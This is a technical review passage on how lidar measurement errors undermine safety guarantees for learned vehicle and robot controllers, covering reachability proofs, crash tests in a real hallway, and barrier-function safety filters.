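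Controllers trained with random errors met the limit under random errors in five of the six tasks. In the car's run task, this training gave almost no protection against chosen errors, and the cost was still 184.

In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) study errors that are linked over time, which are closer to a drifting bias or a lasting gap in the scan. They limit how much the error can change between steps, and relax that limit as the attack continues. For policies trained with Liu and colleagues' method, switching from errors chosen separately at each step to linked errors raised the cost from 8.6 to 25.3 in one task and from 4.6 to 29.3 in another. In two other tasks, the costs hardly differed.

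TCRL trains a network to estimate the highest future cost that errors could produce, and constrains that estimate. It is also designed to make rewards harder for an attacker to predict. TCRL reduced the two costs under linked errors to 3.8 and 1.6, but it did worse than Liu and colleagues' method in all four tasks when errors were chosen separately at each step to raise the cost.

Xu and colleagues' results also suggest that the harm from random errors varies a lot between trained policies. Random errors raised the cost of ordinary PPO-Lagrangian from 0 to 54.5 in one of their four tasks but hardly changed it in the other three. In the car's circle task, one of those three, the cost rose from 0.18 to 0.22, whereas Liu and colleagues measured a rise from 1.3 to 29.6 in a task of the same name.

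A policy that is robust to other disturbances is not necessarily robust to observation errors. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, found that rewarding a policy for keeping its actions varied helps it satisfy constraints when its actions are noisy. Liu and colleagues found that strengthening the same kind of reward did not protect policies against observation errors. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) gives guarantees for safety limits when an adversary disturbs the environment. These guarantees would suit a gust of wind or an aggressive driver better than a wrong lidar reading.

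Average cost can also be the wrong quantity to limit. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) requires every policy used during training, not just the final one, to satisfy a safety condition. A program called a shield tracks all the states the agent could be in, given its observations, and removes actions that the safety condition rules out. A shield for a car would need a model of which scans are possible in each state, including scans with missing returns.

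## A proof for a lidar-steered car and its crashes in a real hallway

Unlike a limit on average cost, which allows some crashes, a reachability proof rules out crashes from every starting state in a chosen set, provided the real car and sensor behave like the models in the proof. Ivanov and colleagues obtained such proofs for several controllers that steer directly from lidar, then tested the same controllers in a real hallway, where two of them crashed in 18 of 20 runs.

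### The car and the hallway as equations

The modelled car drives at constant throttle through a hallway 1.5 m wide, where every corner is a 90° right turn. The network controls only the steering angle δ. With position (x₁, x₂), speed v and heading θ, the rates of change are

ẋ₁ = v cos θ and ẋ₂ = v sin θ

v̇ = 1.633(2.4 − v)

θ̇ = (v/0.45) tan δ

The car's speed approaches 2.4 m/s, and its axles are 0.45 m apart. Ivanov and colleagues fitted the constants to their own car. They left out the slip angle, the small difference between the direction a car points and the direction it moves, because most verification tools can't handle the inverse tangent in its formula. They saw little loss of accuracy at this speed.

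The wheels turn by at most 15°, so the car's tightest turn has a radius of 1.7 m, more than the width of the hallway. Suppose the car is in the middle of the hallway at top speed, and its tightest turn would leave it in the middle of the next hallway. If it starts that turn 0.3 seconds late, it reaches the far wall. The network receives a scan every tenth of a second, so three bad scans in a row when the turn should start can cause a crash.

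The lidar model gives the exact distance along each beam. A beam at angle α from the car's heading θ points in direction θ + α. The wall it hits is found by comparing this direction with the directions of the two corners, and the reading is the perpendicular distance to that wall divided by a cosine. Near a turn there are four walls, so each beam has four possible formulas. If no wall is within 5 m, the reading is 5 m, because the researchers found their scanner unreliable beyond that distance.

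### Training twelve controllers

The network received a reward of 10 − 0.05δ² for each step without a crash, where δ is the steering angle in degrees, and a penalty of 100 for a crash. Steering at the full 15° brought a penalty of 11.25, more than the 10 points for avoiding a crash, so the network learned to steer gently. Ivanov and colleagues hoped this would also make the network easier to verify. They removed the steering penalty in turns, where it could cause training to settle on a poor solution.

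They trained the controllers with two algorithms. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) trains two networks together. A critic estimates the future reward of a steering angle for a given scan, and an actor learns to choose angles with high estimates. TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, so the actor is less likely to learn angles whose reward one critic overestimates. After training, only the actor steers the car.

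Each algorithm produced six controllers that read 21 lidar beams, spaced 11.5° apart from 115° on one side to 115° on the other. Three of the controllers had 64 neurons in each of their two hidden layers, and the other three had 128. All the training used the exact lidar model.

### How Verisig follows every possible drive

Verisig, a program from the same research group, replaces the network's neurons with differential equations like those for the car. It can do this because each neuron applies the S-shaped function y = tanh(z), which satisfies dy/dz = 1 − y². Another program, Flow*, then computes the reachable states of the car and the network together. It represents each set of states as a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error.

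At each control step, Flow* computes all the scans the lidar model gives for the current set of states, then all the steering angles the network could output, and then the next set of states. A proof must cover 70 steps, or 7 seconds, with no state less than 0.3 m from a wall.

The error intervals grow along the way, especially when a beam runs nearly parallel to a wall, because a small uncertainty in the heading then becomes a large one in the reading. Ivanov and colleagues therefore cut the 20 cm starting range into 0.5 cm slices and verified each slice separately. When that failed, they tried 0.2 cm and then 0.1 cm slices.

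Seven of the twelve controllers were proved safe. Five were TD3 controllers, for which 40 slices of 0.5 cm were enough, and two were DDPG controllers, which needed 100 slices of 0.2 cm. Each proof took 42 to 115 hours of processor time, spread over many cores. The other four DDPG controllers had no proof after ten hours on slices of 0.1 cm, and the software crashed on the remaining TD3 controller.

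### Why each beam multiplies the cases

The network took only about a tenth of the computing time. Most of the rest went to modeling the car and the walls, especially the lidar readings. If a beam might hit either side of a corner, its reading has two possible formulas, and the program has to follow both. Each such beam can double the number of cases, and each case can split again at later steps. One uncertain beam at each of ten steps could produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases.

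More beams make such splits more common. Suppose the direction of a corner relative to the car is uncertain by 1°. When beams are 11.5° apart, there is about a 9% chance that one falls in that range, but when the scanner uses all 1,081 beams, 0.25° apart, about four fall in it at every step.

Narrow slices keep the uncertainty small, so the 21-beam proofs needed an average of 1.2 to 2.8 cases per slice. With 41 beams and the smaller network, each slice took an average of 3.3 hours to verify. Two of the 100 slices were still unfinished after 24 hours, so the proof does not cover 4 mm of the starting range. Ivanov and colleagues could not verify the larger network with 41 beams, or either network with 61.

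*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018) had avoided part of this difficulty by assuming that the lidar never rotates, as on a quadrotor that always faces the same way. The cosine in each beam's formula is then constant, so the reading for a given wall changes linearly with position. A car that turns a corner can't satisfy this assumption.

### Where the limit stands now

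No later proof seems to have gone beyond 41 beams for a network that steers directly from a scan, though verification has become much faster for other systems. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) introduced CLIPPER, which analyses the network and the vehicle's motion in one calculation on graphics processors and subdivides the problem where its bounds are too loose. It solved 10 of 12 standard test problems, more than any of the five other tools tested. But those problems have at most 12 state variables, and their networks receive the state itself, so they don't need a lidar model, whose walls would multiply the cases to check.

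Ivanov and colleagues suggested using the structure of the surroundings to avoid long proofs. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) does this for a small racing car by checking one track segment at a time. The car must reach the end of each segment within 30 steps. The model is much simpler than the hallway model, because the car moves on a grid and the controller gets the car's current segment from a perfect detector.

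*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) removes the beams from the proof. A network and a filter use 21 beams to estimate how far the car is from its intended path, and the proof uses a statistical bound on the error of that estimate. The number of beams no longer determines the number of cases, but the result holds with 95% confidence instead of certainty. The proof must still cover many cases because the controller always steers 15° left or right, so a small uncertainty about the car's distance from the path can lead to opposite commands.

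Geng and colleagues limit this growth by merging similar cases into larger sets. With at most 25 cases per step, the calculation took 49 hours and guaranteed a clearance of 9 cm from the walls. With a limit of 100, it took 109 hours and guaranteed 21 cm. Raising the limit to 500 tripled the time without improving the clearance. The starting positions covered a box of 20 cm by 1 m, but the drives lasted only five seconds and were entirely simulated.

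### Ten runs per controller in a real hallway

Ivanov and colleagues tested all twelve 21-beam controllers in a hallway with the same dimensions as the model. Each controller made ten 7-second runs with most of the shiny surfaces covered and ten with them uncovered. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, which is easier than staying 0.3 m away from the walls. In the table, "DDPG 64-1" is the first of the three DDPG controllers with 64 neurons per layer.

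| Controller | Proof with exact lidar | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG 64-1 | Yes | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG 64-2 | Yes | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| DDPG 64-3 | No | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG 128-1 | No | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG 128-2 | No | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DDPG 128-3 | No | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| TD3 64-1 | Yes | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
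| TD3 64-2 | Yes | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 64-3 | Yes | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 128-1 | Yes | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 128-2 | Yes | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 128-3 | No | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

With the shiny surfaces covered, 109 of 120 runs were safe. Controllers with a proof were safe in 64 of 70 runs (91%), and controllers without one in 45 of 50 (90%), so having a proof made no visible difference. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour in this setting, which is a stronger claim than these results support. The high rate for both groups suggests that the exact lidar model was close to reality, though not a perfect match, once the surfaces were covered. The researchers blame the remaining crashes on lidar faults they could not eliminate.

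With the surfaces uncovered, the TD3 controllers were safe in 54 of 60 runs and the DDPG controllers in 22 of 60. The two DDPG controllers with proofs had 0 and 2 safe runs out of ten, while two without proofs had 8 each. A gap as large as 0 to 8 would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand such comparisons.

Ten runs are too few to estimate precisely how often any one controller drives safely. For 9 safe runs out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of safe runs is about 55% to 99.7%, so a TD3 controller might still crash in almost half its runs. The evidence for a difference between the algorithms is much stronger. Every TD3 controller did better than every DDPG controller, which would have a 1 in 924 chance of happening if the algorithm made no difference.

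Ivanov and colleagues suspect that controllers that need narrower slices to be verified are more sensitive to their inputs. The comparison between TD3 and DDPG fits this idea, but the results among the DDPG controllers do not. The two DDPG controllers that were safe in 8 of 10 runs could not be verified even with the narrowest slices, while those with proofs at 0.2 cm did much worse.

The researchers then reproduced the crashes in simulation by removing five beams at random around the corner. DDPG 64-1 was safe in 24% of these runs, DDPG 128-2 in 51%, TD3 64-1 in 75% and TD3 128-1 in 83%. The DDPG controllers again did worse, which makes missing returns a convincing explanation for the real crashes. However, the researchers could not use either algorithm to train a controller that withstood the missing returns.

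### Why the proof was sound and still did not apply

The theorem covers only exact scans, so it does not establish how the network responds when a shiny door 1 m away returns no light and the lidar records 5 m. The crashes do not contradict the theorem, because its assumption about the sensor was false.

The proof did not cover ordinary jitter either. An exact scan of the hallway depends on only three numbers, the car's two coordinates and its heading, so all the exact scans lie on a surface with at most three dimensions inside the 21-dimensional space of possible scans. Randomly changing each reading by a centimetre almost always moves the scan off that surface. The controllers evidently coped with real jitter when the shiny surfaces were covered, but the proof did not guarantee that they would.

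Extending the proof to missing returns by brute force would take a very long time. There are 20,349 ways to choose five missing beams out of 21. If the same five stayed missing for a whole drive, and each pattern took 42 hours to check, like the quickest of the original proofs, checking them all would take about 97 years of processor time. If any number of beams could fail, and the failed beams could change from step to step, there would be more than two million possible patterns at each step.

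The four controllers simulated with five missing beams crash, so no correct program, however fast, could prove them safe against every such pattern. A safety proof would require assuming fewer failures or changing the controller.

### Simulating the faults instead of proving safety

Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, estimated risk from simulated drives instead. They trained six new hallway controllers and ran each one 50,000 times with each of three lidar models:

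- exact distances with a little uniform noise
- the same distances, but with five randomly chosen beams missing throughout the run
- scans from a generative network trained on data from the real hallway

With uniform noise alone, each controller kept the car at least 4 to 9 cm farther from the walls than required in 90% of runs, depending on the controller. With five missing beams, the car came too close in about one run in ten, by at least 3 to 16 cm across controllers. With the generative network, it came too close by at least 5 to 12 cm in the same share of runs.

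The controllers' ranking also changed. The one with the widest margin under uniform noise, where the distances were almost perfect, came closest to the walls on the generative network's more realistic scans. Choosing a controller by its uniform-noise results would therefore have selected the worst one for those scans.

The generative network's scans also led to steering commands closer to those from real scans. On the straight part of the hallway, they differed by about 1° to 2° on average, compared with 2° to 8° for the other two lidar models. Removing five random beams was hardly more realistic there than removing none. Ivanov and colleagues had reproduced many of the crashes by removing beams around the corner, so the location of the missing beams seems to matter more than their number.

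*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* describes a monitor meant to warn of a crash while the car is driving. A separate network predicts the car's next five positions from its last five, and the monitor raises an alarm if the car seems likely to come within 0.3 m of a wall. This gives half a second of warning, in which the car travels 1.2 m at top speed. With five lidar beams missing, the monitor caught only 48% of violations when it made no allowance for prediction error, so the researchers added a safety margin that adapts to recent errors and retrained the predictor on difficult cases. But the monitor receives the car's exact position and an exact map, which a car that has to work out its position from the same faulty lidar would not have.

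### A model of missing returns learned from real runs

In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) account for missing lidar returns in their proof. They start with the exact scan and apply a noise model trained on real data. They distinguish two kinds of noise by how the error Δ(x), the difference between the noisy and exact scans, changes with the state x.

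Noise is "benign" if Δ changes slowly as the state changes. For every ε_x > 0, there must be an ε_Δ > 0 such that

‖x − x'‖ ≤ ε_x implies ‖Δ(x) − Δ(x')‖ ≤ ε_Δ

A constant bias satisfies this condition, even if it is large. Noise is "adversarial" if some set of states X_a has errors that differ sharply from the rest:

‖Δ(x) − Δ(x_a)‖ > ε_a for every state x and every x_a in X_a, for some ε_a > 0

Even without an attacker, a small movement of the car can bring a lidar beam onto a shiny door and change the beam's reading by metres.

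Neither definition works if taken literally. Any error with a maximum size counts as benign, because ε_Δ can be as large as necessary. No non-empty set X_a meets the other condition, because x can equal x_a, which makes the difference zero. But the intended distinction is clear, and it determines how Waite and colleagues model each kind of noise.

Waite and colleagues trained a classifier that labels each lidar beam as working or failed, given the car's position, its heading and the exact scan. A working beam keeps its exact distance, and a failed one reads the maximum. A network that generated whole scans couldn't jump from 1 m to 5 m, because a neural network's output changes continuously with its input. It would produce readings in between that no real lidar gives, and a proof would have to cover them all.

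The training data came from 115 real runs recorded by Ivanov and colleagues. The recordings did not include the car's position, so a particle filter estimated it by comparing many possible positions with the scans and the car's equations. Waite and colleagues labelled a beam as failed when its reading differed from the exact distance by more than a threshold. The smallest classifier labelled all 21 beams correctly in 61% of scans, and the largest did so in 100%.

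Those accuracies don't show how well the classifier would work on new scans, because Waite and colleagues trained it on all 115 runs and kept no test set. A perfect score on training data could mean that the largest network had memorised the failures. They did this because they had so little data, and planned a proper cross-validation for later.

### Simulated crash rates against real ones

Simulated drives are a partial check, because the car soon leaves the recorded paths. The table compares real runs in the uncovered hallway with two kinds of simulation, for the four controllers that appear in both. The learned noise model is the medium-sized classifier that Waite and colleagues later used in their proof.

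| Controller | Safe in real runs | Safe with five missing beams | Safe with learned noise model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG 64-1 | 0% | 24% | 16% |
| DDPG 128-2 | 40% | 51% | 88% |
| TD3 64-1 | 90% | 75% | 64% |
| TD3 128-1 | 90% | 83% | 95% |

Across all twelve controllers, the learned model's safe rate differed from the real one by an average of 15 percentage points. Waite and colleagues call the numbers of crashes very close, which is true for many controllers given only ten real runs each, but DDPG 128-2 is a clear exception. If its true safe rate were 88%, only about one in 2,500 sets of ten runs would have four or fewer safe runs. All five sizes of classifier gave between 84% and 89% for this controller, so a larger network would not have fixed the problem. The mismatch appears only in an appendix, while the main text compares four other controllers.

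For the four controllers in the table, removing five beams around the corner predicted the real rates better overall than the learned noise model did. The sample is small, and the starting positions may have differed between the simulations, but the result is still a reason not to assume that learning from real data makes a noise model more accurate.

Waite and colleagues also compared steering commands from modelled and real scans. The average difference was small, but the largest sometimes reached 30°, the full steering range from left to right. At top speed, an error of that size for one control step changes the car's heading by about 16°.

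### The proof with a denoiser

For the new proof, Waite and colleagues added a denoiser, a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons that converts a noisy scan into an estimate of the exact one. The original controller, TD3 64-2, then steers from the cleaned scan. Verisig analyzed the exact lidar model, the classifier, the denoiser, the controller and the car's motion over 70 steps. It proved that the car gets around the first right turn without a crash from any position in a 20 cm range across the hallway, provided it starts exactly 9 m from the wall ahead and exactly parallel to the side walls.

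The classifier made the proof much harder. When the car's position was slightly uncertain, a beam could be either working or failed, and Verisig had to analyze both cases. The researchers began with slices 0.025 mm wide, 200 times narrower than those in the original proof for the same controller, and ended up with 8,236 slices. At the average time per slice, that comes to about 2.8 years of processor time, compared with 90 hours for the original. The two proofs ran on different machines, so the comparison is approximate.

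Unlike the 2019 result, this theorem covers missing returns. But the classifier always predicts the same failures for the same position and heading, while a real beam near its detection limit may fail in one scan and work in the next. The model also adds no jitter to working beams. If someone opened a door or moved a metal bin, the failures could change, and the proof would no longer apply. The denoiser and classifier learned from the same 115 runs, so the proof doesn't show how the denoiser handles failures from any other source.

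The choice of controller also makes the denoiser's benefit hard to judge. TD3 64-2 had already been safe in 9 of 10 uncovered runs without a denoiser. DDPG 64-1, which crashed every time, would have been a better test. Waite and colleagues write that the earlier study had verified all twelve controllers, but that study's results table lists only seven successful proofs.

They left testing the denoiser on the real car for future work, so no published run shows whether it would have prevented any of the crashes in the uncovered hallway.

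## Barrier functions and safety filters when the scan is noisy

Verisig had to follow every possible drive for 7 seconds. A safety filter checks only the next command, by calculating how that command would change a barrier function h, which depends on the car's current state. The calculation is quick enough to run while the car is driving, but an error in the state estimate can make the filter allow a command it should block.

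### Why the barrier condition keeps a car safe

The barrier condition is ḣ ≥ −αh, where ḣ is the rate of change of h and α is a positive constant. Under this condition the product h·e^(αt) never decreases, because its rate of change is (ḣ + αh)·e^(αt), which is zero or more. Therefore

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt)

If h starts at or above zero, it never falls below zero. For example, let h be the distance to a wall minus a minimum distance of 2 m, with α = 1 per second. A car that starts 10 m from the wall is still at least 2.4 m away after three seconds.

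In their neural ODE paper, Xiao and colleagues prove the same result with Nagumo's theorem. A car can become unsafe only by passing through h = 0, and at that point the condition requires ḣ ≥ 0. The proof depends only on the condition at h = 0, so any increasing function of h that is zero there can replace αh.

The pedals set a car's acceleration, which doesn't appear in ḣ when h is a distance. The usual solution, as Xiao, Hasani and colleagues explain in *BarrierNet* (2021), is to apply the condition twice. Define ψ = ḣ + α₁h and require ψ̇ ≥ −α₂ψ. If ψ starts at zero or above, it stays there, and so does h. For a car that approaches a wall at speed v, this limits the acceleration to

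v̇ ≤ α₁α₂h − (α₁ + α₂)v

The limit now depends on speed as well as distance. If both constants are 1 per second, a distance error of 3 cm changes the permitted acceleration by 0.03 m/s². But if the filter estimates the closing speed from two readings a tenth of a second apart, the same 3 cm of jitter gives a speed error of 0.42 m/s, which changes the permitted acceleration by 0.85 m/s².

### How a distance error moves the stopping point

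Suppose a filter controls the closing speed directly and sets it to the highest value the condition allows, v = α(d − d_min), where d is the distance to the wall and d_min is the limit. The filter has only a measured distance d̂ = d + e, so the speed is actually

v = α(d̂ − d_min) = α(d − (d_min − e))

The car therefore settles at d_min − e. With d_min = 2 m and e = 0.5 m, it stops 1.5 m from the wall. If it starts 10 m away and α is 1 per second, it crosses the 2 m limit after 2.8 seconds, even though the condition holds throughout in the filter's calculation. Changing α affects how soon the car crosses the limit but not where it stops.

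If the lidar error e is never larger than ε in either direction, the filter can keep the car at least d_min from the wall by using d_min + ε in place of d_min. The car then settles at d_min + ε − e, which leaves a longer gap when the reading is too short. With d_min = 2 m and ε = 0.5 m, the car stops between 2 m and 3 m from the wall.

Jitter partly averages out if the car can reverse, because it moves back whenever a reading is too short. A car that can only go forward or stop creeps closer each time a reading is too long. With σ = 3 cm, α = 1 per second and a policy that keeps commanding forward motion, a car that starts at the limit is about 6 cm past it after 50 seconds. The creep slows over time but never stops, because Gaussian noise has no maximum value.

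If software records a missing return as the maximum distance, no safety margin can cover the error and still be useful. Suppose a lidar has a range of 20 m and the car must stay at least 2 m from any obstacle. When the car is 2 m from an obstacle, a missing return gives an error of 18 m, so the margin would have to be 18 m. The filter would then stop the car at every reading, because no reading exceeds 20 m.

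A single missing return may do little damage, because a car can't accelerate instantly. But suppose the car is 3 m from the wall and moving at 1 m/s. If the wall returns no light for a full second and the policy accelerates at 3 m/s², the car ends up half a metre from the wall, moving at 4 m/s. It would then have to brake at 16 m/s² to stop in time, well beyond what ordinary tyres can manage.

A filter that uses the shortest of many beams, like Hunter and Enyioha's, has some protection against sensor noise. If every reading is within ε of the true distance, the shortest reading is within ε of the true shortest distance, so the same margin works. If the nearest beam on a long wall fails, the beam next to it gives almost the same distance. The protection disappears when the obstacle is a thin pole that only one or two beams hit, or when a whole shiny panel returns no light.

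### The measurement-robust barrier condition

In 2020, Dean and colleagues extended the margin to a car that moves and turns in two dimensions. They used measurement-robust control barrier functions, which they designed for systems that estimate their state from complex measurements such as camera images.

For many vehicle models, ḣ has one part that does not depend on the command u and another that is proportional to it:

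ḣ = a(x) + b(x)·u

The ordinary condition is then a(x) + b(x)·u + αh(x) ≥ 0. The filter has only an estimate x̂ of the state, but suppose the distance between x and x̂ is at most ε. Suppose also that a, b and h change by at most L_a, L_b and L_h per unit change in the state. Then the left-hand side at the true state can be lower than at the estimate by at most ε(L_a + αL_h + L_b‖u‖). The ordinary condition therefore holds at the true state if

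a(x̂) + b(x̂)·u + αh(x̂) ≥ ε(L_a + αL_h + L_b‖u‖)

For the car driving toward a wall, a = 0, b = −1, L_h = 1 and L_a = L_b = 0. The condition becomes v ≤ α(d̂ − d_min − ε), which is the simple margin again.

The last term matters when the effect of a command is uncertain. If a car drives at speed u beside a wall, at an angle θ towards it, its distance from the wall changes at the rate −u·sin θ. With a heading uncertainty of 2°, a car driving at 10 m/s may be approaching the wall at 0.35 m/s even when its estimated heading is parallel to the wall. With α = 1 per second, this requires an extra 35 cm of clearance, and twice as much at 20 m/s. A fixed margin that is large enough in a car park may therefore be too small on a fast road.

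Sometimes no command satisfies the robust condition. If εL_b is larger than ‖b(x̂)‖, a stronger command raises the right-hand side faster than it can raise the left. No evasive action is then certain to help, and the guarantee holds only if a zero command already satisfies the condition.

The derivation assumes that ε is known and never exceeded. For a small lidar such as the UST-10LX, adding the data sheet's bias limit to three standard deviations of jitter gives an ε of 13 cm. That figure leaves out all missing returns and the grazing-angle bias, which exceeded 20 cm for one of the lidars that Laconte and colleagues tested. Researchers can estimate ε from data instead, but the bound then holds only with some probability.

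### A driving test that kept lidar out of the safety condition

Xiao and colleagues report the clearest driving result for barrier functions with a noisy lidar. In their simulated overtaking test, which uses 100 lidar distances, they ran four controllers 100 times each with noise of an unstated level. The safety value is

h = (distance from a point near the other car)² − R²

where R is the radius of a circle that covers the other car. A negative value means that the overtaking car entered the circle, which Xiao and colleagues treat as a collision.

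| Controller | Safety | Conservativeness | Trajectory error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neural ODE | −17.26 | −13.1 ± 1.49 | 0.46 |
| Proposed method | 1.83 | 1.97 ± 0.06 | 0.36 |
| BarrierNet | 7.69 | 8.51 ± 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Fixed filter | 24.60 | 27.69 ± 1.08 | 0.96 |

Xiao and colleagues don't define the two middle columns precisely. Each safety value is two to three standard deviations below the conservativeness value beside it, which would be expected if "safety" were the lowest value in 100 runs and "conservativeness" were the average.

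The training data came from 200 drives by a controller that used a barrier function and exact states. The plain network learned to imitate that controller from the scan and the states of both cars. It received the other car's correct position in every run, yet it still hit that car when the lidar was noisy. Adding an accurate input therefore doesn't stop a network from relying on an inaccurate one. Xiao and colleagues write that the same network may avoid a collision with clean scans, but the table has no results for clean scans, so the effect of the noise can't be separated from the network's other errors.

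The fixed filter applies the barrier condition as it stands, while BarrierNet makes the condition itself trainable. In the simplest case it is

ḣ ≥ −p(z)·αh

where z is what the network observes and p(z) is a positive number that it outputs. With h = 1 m and α = 2 per second, p = 0.5 lets the car approach at 1 m/s and p = 2 lets it approach at 4 m/s. When h = 0, the car can't approach at all, whatever the value of p. The network can therefore learn when caution is unnecessary without being able to switch off the safety condition.

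The proposed method changes the scan before the network uses it. Because the network's output depends linearly on the 100 lidar values, a small optimisation program can find the smallest change to them that makes the output satisfy the barrier condition. The adjusted values only have to produce a safe command, so they may differ from the true distances. The argument that a solution exists assumes that they can take any value. Results were similar when another network first reduced the 100 values to 12.

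All three safe controllers calculated h from the two cars' positions, which Xiao and colleagues assume come from other sensors. Lidar noise could therefore change the command the network proposed but not the condition the final command had to meet. In principle, the guarantee would be the same if the lidar produced random numbers. The test shows that a barrier function with accurate positions can correct a network misled by its scan, but it did not cover a filter that has to find the other car with the same noisy lidar.

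The results also suggest how little position error the proposed method could tolerate. Xiao and colleagues don't give R, but a squared distance can't be negative, so a safety value of −17.26 is possible only if R is at least 4.15 m. A value of 1.83 therefore puts the car at most 21 cm outside the circle. The same calculation gives at most 84 cm for BarrierNet and 2.3 m for the fixed filter. Xiao and colleagues count a small gap as an advantage because the car stays near the ideal path. If the positions came from ordinary satellite navigation, which can be wrong by metres, the fixed filter's wide gap would be safer.

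Noise in z can also invalidate BarrierNet's guarantee when the command is an acceleration. The guarantee then requires ψ = ḣ + p(z)·α₁h to start at zero or above and stay there. Suppose h is 5 m, the closing speed is 6 m/s and α₁ is 1 per second. With p = 2, ψ is 4. If noise lowers p to 1 in the next scan, ψ falls to −1, although neither car has done anything unexpected. The BarrierNet paper requires p to be a continuous function of z with a limited slope, but this doesn't prevent p from jumping when z jumps.

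### A walking robot that builds its barriers from the scan

*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) takes obstacle positions directly from the lidar. The robot is a four-legged Unitree Go2 that walks at up to 2 m/s, and the lidar's 120 beams cover the full circle up to 5 m. Each valid return becomes an obstacle point with its own barrier function, which is zero when the point is on an ellipse around the robot and positive when the point is outside it. The ellipse extends 24 cm beyond the body at the front and sides.

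An ordinary filter can let a robot reach a place where it isn't yet touching anything but can no longer stop in time. SAFTER therefore predicts what would happen if the robot braked immediately. It checks all 120 points at 20 moments over the next four seconds, which gives 2,400 conditions, and then checks the stopping position against a larger ellipse. A smooth formula combines all these conditions into one number that is never larger than the smallest of them. The filter therefore needs only one inequality and can calculate the nearest safe command directly.

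Cinun and Hu prove that the robot in their model stays safe if the filter acts continuously. They state that the guarantee does not cover "arbitrary LiDAR noise", hidden obstacles, moving obstacles, or errors in how the legs follow commands. The safe set is the region outside the measured points, so a reading that is 30 cm too long puts the boundary of that set 30 cm behind the real surface.

The large ellipse still leaves a good deal of room for ordinary errors. When the robot has stopped, every measured point straight ahead or to the side must be at least 84 cm from its body. Jitter and bias of a few centimetres would take up little of that distance. Cinun and Hu did not derive the distance from a lidar error bound, but an engineer could subtract such a bound from it to find the remaining clearance.

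A beam with no valid return produces no obstacle point and therefore no barrier. If an obstacle vanished from the scan while the robot was walking towards it at top speed, the robot would cover the 84 cm in 0.42 seconds, or about four scans. Thin objects can also fall between beams, which are 3° apart and leave gaps of 10 cm at 2 m and 26 cm at 5 m. False short readings add obstacle points where there is no obstacle. A single raindrop detected at 10 cm would put a point inside the ellipse, and the combined condition would fail even if the other 119 readings showed open space.

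Cinun and Hu varied the layout of the obstacles in simulation but report no test with added range noise. With the filter on, the robot failed in 1.2%, 11.4% and 38.6% of runs in three layouts that were increasingly unlike those used in training. Failures include falls, collisions with obstacles and contact with the boundary wall. These results show how far the complete robot can depart from a guarantee about a simplified model, even without added sensor errors.

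The real robot was exposed to real lidar errors and reached its goal in 22 of 30 runs on one course and 23 of 30 on another, compared with 17 and 5 for a closed-form filter that checks only the current state. Cinun and Hu report only success rates for the real courses, so it is unclear how many of the 15 failures were collisions or whether a bad reading caused any of them.

### A predictive controller that learns its barrier from lidar

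Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learn a barrier function from lidar data. Their controller, PECTS, simulates many command sequences with a learned model of the robot, discards those that break the barrier condition and carries out the first command of the best remaining sequence. It plans 0.5 to 0.8 seconds ahead in steps of 0.02 seconds.

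The barrier is a neural network that takes the robot's state as input. Its training labels come from a simulated lidar with 36 beams and a range of 5 m, which Kaypak and colleagues call a safety sensor. Software places the robot's outline at many nearby positions and labels a position unsafe if the outline touches a lidar point. All other positions within range count as safe. For a robot controlled by acceleration, the software enlarges the outline when the robot would be moving towards the point.

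Because the robot moves in discrete steps with random disturbances, the condition limits the average fall in h:

E[h(next state)] ≥ 0.95·h(current state)

A fall of 5% every 0.02 seconds corresponds to α ≈ 2.6 per second. Kaypak and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the probability that h becomes negative within a given number of steps. In one example drive, their bound was close to zero for the next half second, but it rose near obstacles when the period was extended to 0.8 or 1 second. An older bound stayed close to 100% throughout.

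These bounds cover small Gaussian disturbances to the robot's motion, which in the simulations shift its position by about 0.6 mm per step along each axis. The controller receives the exact state, and Kaypak and colleagues don't mention errors in the lidar distances. They state that the bounds apply to real collisions only if every state with h ≥ 0 is truly safe. Wrong lidar readings could make that assumption false by putting wrong labels into the training data.

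An occasional missing lidar return has little effect on a learned barrier, because the network trains on labels from many scans and most of them are right. A glass door that never returns light is much worse. Every scan would label the doorway safe, so the network would learn an opening there, and the error would remain after training even if the robot later carried a perfect sensor. SAFTER rebuilds its barrier at every scan, so it does not carry errors from one scan to the next, but an error in the current scan affects the current command.

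Even exact distances can produce wrong labels when the beams are far apart. If the 36 beams cover a full circle, they are 10° apart and hit a wall 2 m away at points about 35 cm apart. The simulated robot is 20 cm wide, so its outline can overlap the wall between two points without touching either. Scans from other positions usually fill such gaps, and the trained barrier that Kaypak and colleagues show classifies every unsafe state as unsafe.

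PECTS had no safety violations across six tasks, with five trained policies tested for 200 episodes each. This is strong evidence that it is safe for a simulated robot with exact lidar and an exactly known position. To test the effect of range errors, researchers would need to add them to the safety sensor during training, then count collisions in the simulator's true geometry. Adding noise to the lidar only after training would change nothing, because the finished barrier doesn't use the scan.

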